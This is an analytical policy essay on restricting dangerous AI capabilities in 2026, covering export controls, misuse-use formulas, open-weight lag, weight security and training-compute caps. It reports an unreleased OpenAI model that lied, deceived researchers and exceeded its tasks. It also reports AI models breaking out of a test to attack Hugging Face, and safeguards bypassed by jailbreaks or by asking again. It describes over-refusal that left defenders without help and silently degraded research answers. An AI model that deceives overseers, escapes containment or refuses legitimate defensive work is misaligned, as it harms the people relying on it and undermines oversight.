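Three days after the June launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. It used its authority over exports, which also covers showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers to consider whether they now need controls on their users' nationality.

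The department acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the suspension removed almost no dangerous ability that other models didn't already provide. However, most of this account comes from Anthropic, which wanted the suspension lifted, and the government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) analysed it.

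One argument for the government's caution is that somebody who gets past a filter with a harmless request might be able to adapt the method to a harmful one. Anthropic replies that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that a small breach lets through only those requests. That is a sensible design, but it protects people only if getting those requests through doesn't make it easier to get harmful ones through. The Amazon demonstration alone couldn't show whether that condition holds.

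Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. This follows if no model resists all jailbreaks. A government could still have good reason to recall a model, but it would need some measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily others could find the technique. The June case would apparently have scored low on the first criterion.

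The restriction ended in two steps. On 26 June the government let about 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, writing in a letter that a licence is "no longer required" (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

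The White House dealt with OpenAI more informally in the same period, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box* puts the delay before wider release at twelve days. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI went along but said at the time that such a process should not become the long-term default.

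### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after naming it the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI chose to impose this restriction itself, and it is still in place. When OpenAI began selling the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, it again rated the model critical for cybersecurity and tightened the filters, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

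In late September OpenAI went further and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) gives a similar account from the New York Times. OpenAI never gave anyone outside the company access to the model, and customers went straight to GPT-6.2 instead.

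The Mythos restrictions keep a capable tool away from people with bad intentions, so it makes sense to grant access to trustworthy users. Vetting users would not have solved the problem with GPT-6.1, because a model that exceeds its instructions is dangerous even when an honest hospital administrator uses it.

### Use inside the company and theft of the weights

Restrictions on customers don't limit what a developer does with its own model. AI Central notes that one of the two OpenAI models that broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, which no customer could use. Internal use also matters when the worrying ability is AI research itself. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for speeding up the development of new AI, and few customers could do as much with that ability as OpenAI's own researchers. The June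 order was unusual because it restricted use inside a developer, though only by foreign staff.

Theft of a model's weights is the other gap in these restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the policy research organisation RAND, is the fullest treatment of the problem. It defines five security levels by the strongest theft attempt each should probably withstand.

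| Level | Who it should keep out | Rough scale of the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist with little time or money |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
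| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

In 2024, RAND considered level 5 out of reach and thought that a laboratory would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. Whether a restriction holds depends on who is trying to steal the model. A laboratory at level 3 can keep its model from a criminal gang, but not from a major state that makes the theft a priority. More valuable weights attract more capable thieves, so a laboratory has to keep moving up the levels to stay as safe as it was.

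Selling a filtered version of a restricted model makes the model's weights harder to protect. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and the classifiers that distinguish them run separately from it. A thief who copied the weights behind Fable would therefore have most of what Anthropic withholds from the public, and would only have to remove the refusals trained into the model. RAND recommends keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, but a product with hundreds of millions of users has to run on many machines, probably in several companies' data centres.

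### When a restriction is worth its cost

A restriction on use also stops people who would have done something useful. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025) calls this the Misuse–Use Tradeoff and argues that restricting a capability is justified when measures at later stages are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and a targeted restriction is available. Later measures, such as limiting the damage from misuse and punishing whoever did it, usually distinguish misuse from legitimate use better, because by then people know what somebody did with the model's output. Nuclear weapons are the standard exception, since defence against them is hard and retaliation is a terrible remedy.

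The 2023 preprint turns the tradeoff into a formula, which amounts to

R = (M × h) / (U × v) × (t × a) / (f × b)

M is the number of misuses and h the average harm of each; U is the number of legitimate uses and v their average value. The restriction catches a share t of the misuses and, by mistake, a share f of the legitimate uses. It removes a fraction a of the harm from the misuses it catches and a fraction b of the value from the uses it catches. R is thus the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, and the restriction does more good than harm when R exceeds 1. (In the preprint's verbal definition the second ratio is upside down, with the loss to legitimate use on top. The equation has it the right way round.)

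Suppose users make a million legitimate security requests worth $10 each and 100 harmful ones that cause $50,000 of damage each. Without a filter, misuse does $5 million of harm and legitimate use provides $10 million of benefit. A filter that blocks 90 percent of the harmful requests and 5 percent of the legitimate ones prevents $4.5 million of harm and loses $0.5 million of benefit, so R is 9. If the developer tightens it to block 95 percent of the harmful requests and 20 percent of the legitimate ones, R falls to about 2.4. The filter is still well worth having, but the tightening is a mistake because it prevents only another $0.25 million of harm and loses another $1.5 million of benefit.

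Anthropic's June classifier may have been such an adjustment. It caused more false alarms in order to block a technique that, on the company's own evidence, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 reduces b, because the user still gets a decent answer. Better filters help more. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, as Help Net Security reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, and nearly all blocked requests were harmless, R rose by a factor of about 1/0.45, or 2.2.

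The Mythos restrictions meet the first two conditions fairly well. Repairing software takes time, so for a while attackers could exploit flaws that nobody had fixed, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its newer partners could affect more than 100 million people. The restrictions do less well on targeting. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a user who asks for the most effective ways to hack a network. The user might be a criminal or the person responsible for protecting the network, and the request alone isn't enough to tell which. Vetting distinguishes between such users better than a filter because it uses information the filter lacks, but it only covers people who have been able to apply.

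### The defenders who are kept out

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best example supporting this objection. According to AI Central, commercial models refused on safety grounds to help the company's security staff analyse the attack logs, so the staff had to investigate with open-weight models on their own machines. The logs presumably triggered the filters because, as records of an attack, they resembled material for carrying one out.

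Anthropic accepts the general point, writing in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most one for every thousand in need. The first partners included some of the world's richest technology companies, which already employ large security teams, while a small water utility was unlikely to be included. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had no clear timeline for a broader scheme. Researchers who study AI models also lose access. *Behold Mythos!* recounts that at launch Anthropic weakened Fable 5's answers to some AI research requests without telling users, who therefore could not know to ask for an exemption, and changed this only after protests.

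How strong the objection is depends on what defenders lack. Anthropic says the bottleneck in security is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws rather than finding them. If so, more people searching for flaws would mostly add to the backlog. Disclosure is also risky, since Mythos took only 31 minutes to write a working exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. On this view, a few well-chosen defenders should get access first, and others should follow as repairs catch up. But Mythos can also write repairs, so defenders without access lose help with the bottleneck too. Even with a head start, defenders don't find every flaw. In a statement quoted by Help Net Security, Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures.

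By November Anthropic had found a partial way round the dilemma. Its Claude Security product runs on Mythos 5.2, and Enterprise customers can use it without going through the cyber vetting programme. They can have the model scan their code for flaws and track the repairs, but they can't use it freely for other work. This restricts the task instead of the person, and suits any defensive job that a developer has foreseen and built a product for. A code scanner would not have helped Hugging Face's staff, who needed to reconstruct an attack from its logs.

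## How a restricted capability spreads and what the delay is worth

The value of restricting one model depends on how long it takes someone else to offer the same capability without restrictions, and on what defenders can finish in that time.

### Why the largest developers get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model how a capability spreads as training gets cheaper. They treat a model's performance, p, as depending on i, the money its developer spends on training compute:

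p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here fₕ converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while fₐ converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better methods. As both improved, the cost of training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect from a performance effect. Through the access effect, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can afford it. Through the performance effect, all developers, including the richest, get more performance from a given budget. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to appear first in the models of whoever spends most. Smaller developers reach the same level later, after the leaders have advanced further.

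The paper illustrates this with three kinds of developer but gives them no budgets. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability would cost $4 billion today, and that the cost falls to a quarter of its previous level each year. A laboratory with $1 billion to spend can afford the capability after one year, a company with $10 million after 4.3 years, and an individual with $10,000 after 9.3 years. The wait between any two of them, in years, is

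ln(larger budget / smaller budget) / ln 4

When the company gets the capability, the laboratory can afford a training run 100 times as expensive as the company's. If the laboratory also doubles its spending every year, it reaches the capability after eight months instead of twelve. The others still reach it on the same dates as before, so they lag further behind the laboratory. A lag can therefore be longer simply because the danger appeared earlier.

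The example assumes that everyone has equal access to new methods and can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax both assumptions. Leading developers keep some of their best methods secret, which lengthens the wait for everyone else. The wait is much shorter if a developer publishes its model's weights. If the company in the example did so, the individual could have the capability five years earlier without training a model.

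Leaders can also lose their advantage at a performance ceiling, where further improvement stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more on them now improves them very little. This matters for defence because a leader's better model may be able to find and fix the weaknesses that a follower's model would exploit. Near a ceiling, the leader can still run more copies, but the outcome depends much more on whether the activity favours attackers. Some dangers may not start with the biggest spenders. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could play a crucial role in developing bioweapons.

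### How long the lag has been

Open-weight models provide the most useful measure of the catch-up lag, because nobody can withdraw them after people download them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research organisation's estimates of this lag, most of which use an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The usual method is to find the best open model and work out how long ago a closed model first scored as well.

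*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it.

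| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, open models of January to September 2025 | Hacking tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

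These figures don't establish a trend. AISI found a narrowing gap in hacking, while Epoch AI's general figure grew slightly and its newest hacking figure is at the top of AISI's range. Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost half, so a measured gap of four months would really be seven or eight. AISI's tests have a different weakness, because no defenders respond to attacks on its simulated networks. AISI also probably underestimates the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

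More seriously, researchers can calculate a lag only for levels that open models have already reached, so the average leaves out the capabilities that are hardest to copy until somebody copies them. The lag has also varied widely between advances. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but the first really capable open reasoning model appeared four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

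The leaders' current advantage can thus be larger than a short lag suggests. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 reached that score, Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 then overtook GLM-5.2, but it still failed at the hardest levels of tests that involved turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI warns that its figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made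 in April 2026.

Such a capability is likely to spread without the safeguards that developers put on their own products. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again.

### What a fixed capability costs to use

Somebody who downloads a model pays only for inference. How fast that cost falls is open to dispute, partly because people measure it in different ways. The price per token is easy to look up, but a cheap model may need many more tokens to finish the same job. For an attacker who can tell whether an attack has worked, the relevant figure is

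cost per success = tokens per attempt × price per token / success rate

AISI's figures show that a cheaper model's price advantage can be smaller or larger on individual tasks than over a long run. A run of 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated networks cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made DeepSeek 71 times cheaper. On individual tasks that both models always solved, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28, which made it 45 times cheaper. GLM-5.2 was 1.8 times cheaper than Opus 4.6 for the long run but 2.5 times cheaper per task. These comparisons use advertised prices and leave out every task that one of the models sometimes failed. The omission matters because an attacker saves nothing by using a model that costs a tenth as much per attempt but succeeds a tenth as often.

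The hardware is also becoming easier to get. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A group that avoids renting computers because the provider might notice what it is doing therefore has to wait somewhat longer than it takes open-weight models to catch up, but probably not many years.

### Why a limit on a fixed capability has to tighten

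In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner (2025), an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government with a frontier target wants to watch or restrain the most advanced systems, whatever they can do at the time. A government with a fixed-capability target wants to keep one ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, away from everyone who might misuse it. Frontier policies concern a few very expensive projects, while fixed-capability policies concern more people every year because the ability keeps getting cheaper.

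Toner compares this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch the large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. Real bombs never became that easy to make, but Toner thinks AI is following the imaginary path, and that capabilities that first need a world-class computing cluster often need only a gaming chip within a couple of years.

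She therefore proposes treating the gap between the frontier and widely available models as an adaptation buffer, a period in which people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner supports limited restrictions that delay wide availability, as long as somebody uses the delay to prepare. She also wants better forecasts, because preparation can begin as soon as a capability is clearly coming, even if no model has it yet. She thought biology had already reached that point. OpenAI had written, in discussing its early 2025 research tool Deep Research, that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

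The uranium comparison is persuasive for chips and model weights, which most proposals would limit, but less so for materials outside the computer. Better algorithms may make it cheaper to get instructions for building a virus, but they don't by themselves make it easier to get synthetic DNA from a company that checks its customers.

### The case for keeping dangerous models scarce

Toner was replying to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They propose deterring rival states by threatening sabotage, and a nonproliferation policy to keep terrorists from getting AI they could turn into a weapon. Under this policy, governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, developers would protect their models' weights,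 and public models would refuse dangerous requests.

Their main reason is that the two areas they worry about most favour attackers. An engineered virus copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment, and many natural viruses still have no cure. Power and water systems often run software with known flaws for years or decades, because operators can't interrupt the service or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. Defenders have to deal with every flaw, because one neglected flaw is enough for an attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that people should spread technologies that favour defence and restrict those that favour attack and could cause a catastrophe.

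If they are right that attackers have an advantage, expecting a limit to fail eventually is a poor reason to give it up early. They also set a fairly modest security target, which is to protect weights from terrorists and disloyal employees. They consider protection against the most capable states implausible.

Their argument that controlling chips will be effective is weaker. They cite a correlation of over 95 percent between a model's training compute and its benchmark performance. This shows that more compute makes better models, but the compute needed to reach any given level of performance could still be falling steadily. Denying chips to a terrorist group also achieves little if a legitimate company trains the dangerous model and publishes it.

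Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. This is probably the most practical part of their plan, because at first it has to bind only the few organisations that can train such a model. But the access effect increases that number. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that, within four years of GPT-3, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than it used. A ban that three companies could keep by informal agreement would by then need 29 organisations in countries with different laws to comply, and a single release would be irreversible.

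### Resilience as the alternative

Bernardi and colleagues place the possible responses along a chain of events in which somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use does initial harm, and wider damage follows. Capability-modifying interventions act on the first two links, and adaptation acts on the other three through avoidance, defence and remedy. For a water utility, avoidance might mean making attackers more likely to go to prison, defence might mean repairing the control software, and remedy might mean keeping valves that staff can turn by hand.

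The paper recommends adaptation as a complement to limits on AI. It describes a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring whether they work, and it defines resilience as a society's ability to do this well. The paper acknowledges that the cycle can be very slow. Measures against smoking, for example, took decades after the harm was widely understood.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, make a stronger case for resilience. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium and that open models are only months behind closed ones. A government determined to stop the spread would therefore have to restrict open weights, then access to closed models, and might end up controlling what researchers can publish. One breakthrough that made training cheap could still defeat the effort, and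 the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared for it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual inputs to make it fail. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. They came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they are testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also accept that restricting access to AI might help in the short run.

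In biology, the two sides support some of the same safeguards and disagree mostly about whether governments should also restrict the AI. Kapoor and Narayanan want to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Toner lists similar measures, and Hendrycks and colleagues also approve of DNA screening. Like limits on AI, these measures restrict access at a bottleneck, but the bottleneck is physical, so cheaper training does not remove it.

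Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is politically difficult. It requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities to change how they work. The US federal government has done little of this, they say, because it has too many veto points and too much procedure. A restriction on a few AI companies needs only an executive decision. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. That reform would take years, and if it fails, a country that relied on resilience will have neither the restrictions nor the defences.

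### What defenders can do in four months

Mozilla's work on Firefox is the most encouraging evidence for the adaptation buffer. The company had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous fourteen months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change both to better models and to the company's improved methods of directing them and filtering their output. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla tells other defenders that they "finally have a chance to win, decisively," but may have to put everything else aside.

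Mozilla had unusual advantages, however. It controls the code, employs people who can judge a proposed repair, and can send an update to users everywhere. But a repair doesn't protect users until they install it, and attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, given 18 recent Firefox security patches, built working attacks from 8 of them without human help. In October 2026, less than seven months after Anthropic announced that model, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into one-click attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An important part of the dangerous capability had therefore spread within that time, although the two tests differ and don't show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview.

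A burst of software fixes also gives attackers many clues about how to attack anyone who updates late. Browser makers can respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, but a hospital can't do this for a scanner that runs on discontinued software.

The times in the following table are rough estimates, except for Mozilla's.

| Defence | Who has to act | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Find and fix many flaws in a browser | One company with expert staff | About a month, in Mozilla's case |
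| Deliver browser fixes sooner | The same company and its users | Weeks to months |
| Prepare backup power and manual controls | Each hospital or utility | Months to years |
| Extend screening of DNA orders | Suppliers, then legislators in many countries | Months for willing suppliers, years for the rest |
| Replace old control software in power and water systems | Thousands of operators and their suppliers | Years to decades |
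| Develop broad-spectrum antivirals or a universal flu vaccine | Researchers, regulators and manufacturers | Many years |

Only the first two fit comfortably within a four-month lag. How much a longer delay helps depends on how fast defenders work. If they secure a fifth of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 41 percent are still vulnerable after four months (0.8⁴) and 21 percent after seven (0.8⁷), so three more months of restriction roughly halve the exposure. If they secure only 1 percent each month, the figures are 96 and 93 percent, and the extra three months help very little. Restrictions lasting months therefore help most where defenders are already quick. Hospitals and power grids need years, and Toner expects delays that long to be the hardest to maintain.

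Work on slow defences has to start before the dangerous model exists. If a defence takes 24 months to build and the lag is 4 months, work must begin 20 months before the capability first appears at the frontier. Toner's proposal therefore relies heavily on forecasts. In biology, a government that had acted on OpenAI's early 2025 warning would have had about 21 months by November 2026, enough to buy a stock of protective masks but probably not to develop a new class of drug. Interim measures can also cover part of the gap. A hospital that can't replace its old software for ten years may still be able to install a generator or practise working on paper.

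Toner concedes that all this might not be enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, or a new technique suddenly makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking, the buffer could be too short to prevent enormous damage. She still thinks preparation is a better use of effort than a long campaign to deny access.

### When the system itself is the danger

Toner limits her argument to misuse. She says it does not apply to the risk that people lose control of AI systems, because humanity has long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none dealing with machines more capable than itself.

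Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to one form of this risk, in which companies and governments gradually hand important decisions to AI systems until nobody can effectively oversee them. Laws can require human approval for certain decisions, and agencies can remove a system that decides badly. These measures suit a slow transfer of authority, in which people can still take it back, but they offer much less protection against a system that resists removal.

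The danger can also come sooner when a system escapes its makers' control, because it can do harm from the laboratory that first builds it. A criminal has to wait for a capability to spread, which gives defenders time to prepare, but here the catch-up lag gives them none. The lag matters only if the first laboratory recognises the danger and holds back. Even then, Pilz and colleagues point out, cheaper training enables more and more developers to build the same uncontrollable system.

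Toner is more favourable to limits with a frontier target, such as preventing that first system from being built. She writes that chip export controls can't stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement, but they might reduce the number of developers who can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier training run may require.

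## Capping training compute

Few organisations can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that Toner mentions, so a law against very large training runs would at first have to apply only to those few. A cap also takes effect before the dangerous system exists, so nobody has to isolate it or decide who may use it.

### Why caps apply to training

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a few chips are enough to run the finished model, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026). Inspectors who want to prevent a training run can watch large data centres, but to stop people from running a finished model, they would have to find every small cluster that holds a copy. Even a state that deleted all its copies could not prove this to a rival, because the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and developers routinely keep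 many copies on different machines during training.

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. But the difference between training and running a model matters just as much to a government that only wants to slow development. A cap that applies only to training is also easier to accept, because people can keep using existing models.

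*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defends training compute as a pragmatic but indirect proxy for the risk that regulators care about. One reason it gives is that tests for dangerous abilities miss any danger the testers didn't think of.

### Thresholds for duties and thresholds for bans

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, but neither law forbids training a larger model. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning towards the total.

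*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a ban in the form of a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead the coalition behind it. The treaty sets three limits on training, one of which applies to post-training, meaning any further training of a model after its first and largest stage.

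| Rule | Operations | What applies above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, monitored threshold | 10²² | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
| Draft treaty, post-training threshold | 10²³ | A ban on further training, including of models older than the treaty |
| Draft treaty, strict threshold | 10²⁴ | A ban on the run |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Risk assessment, mitigation and incident reports |
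| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Incident reports, and a published safety plan from large companies |

The strict threshold would have outlawed models that were already in wide use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a level at which they expected models trained with 2025 methods to be harmless, and left some margin for better methods. Other proposals set the threshold for a ban as high as 10²⁷, according to a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

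Over time, a compute threshold for duties has to rise, while a threshold for a ban has to fall. Frontier developers have doubled their training compute about every six months, so a fixed threshold for duties soon covers developers who are nowhere near the frontier. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ for this reason. In Toner's terms, the EU's threshold has a frontier target, while the ban has a fixed-capability target, so the ban's threshold has to fall as that capability takes less compute to train.

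### How long a fixed cap holds

Let D be the number of operations it would take to train a dangerous system today, C the cap, and g the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After t years the requirement has fallen to

D / gᵗ

and the cap stops protecting anyone when this equals C. Solving for t gives

t = ln(D / C) / ln g

The table shows how many years a cap lasts for different values of D / C and g.

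| D / C | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

A stricter cap gains little time. Making it ten times lower adds 2.1 years at g = 3 and less than seven months at g = 60. Lowering it from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴, an enormous difference for the companies concerned, adds 6.3 years at g = 3.

Nobody knows D. If a dangerous model needs only ten times the permitted compute and regulators assumed a hundred, the cap lasts half as long as they expected. Delay in adopting a cap also weakens it. With g between 3 and 60, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in November 2026 achieves what would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ operations a year earlier, when Scher and colleagues proposed their threshold.

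### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 for g. The low end comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared language models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted the next word in standard texts. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, with an interval from 1.8 to 5.3. If D is a hundred times C, the cap lasts 4.4 years on the central estimate, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.8 years.

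The high end comes from a tentative analysis published in 2025 by Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft treaty. He measured catch-up progress, which is how much less compute later models need to match an earlier model's general capability score. This is closer to what a cap has to withstand, because the concern is general capability rather than word prediction itself, but it is also harder to measure. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and comparing scores counts every saving as progress, including what a later developer saved by copying a stronger model's answers. Part of the gap between 3 and 60 therefore comes from measuring different things.

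An average rate also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. At g = 3, another discovery of that size would shorten the time a cap remains effective by 1.8 years, possibly without warning.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, uses the eight-month figure to estimate how long a rogue project would take to catch up if the leading developers paused and it did not. With a tenth of the leaders' compute, the project would catch up in a little over two years, and with a hundredth it would need about four and a half. The formula is the same, except that the ratio of the two compute budgets replaces D / C. At g = 60, the times would be under seven months and just over a year.

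These times measure how long the project would take to match the paused leaders. If the leaders stopped well before their systems became dangerous, the project would need longer to build a dangerous one. The calculation also assumes that a secret project can improve its methods as fast as the whole field did when it worked in the open, which seems to overestimate the project's speed. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if a pause greatly reduces the number of people working on capabilities and the compute available for their experiments.

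### Would a cap slow the progress that undermines it?

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap could lower g. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked for evidence of this in 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, that were used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. From the paper that introduced each innovation, he calculated the total operations used in its experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many innovations would have fit within various caps.

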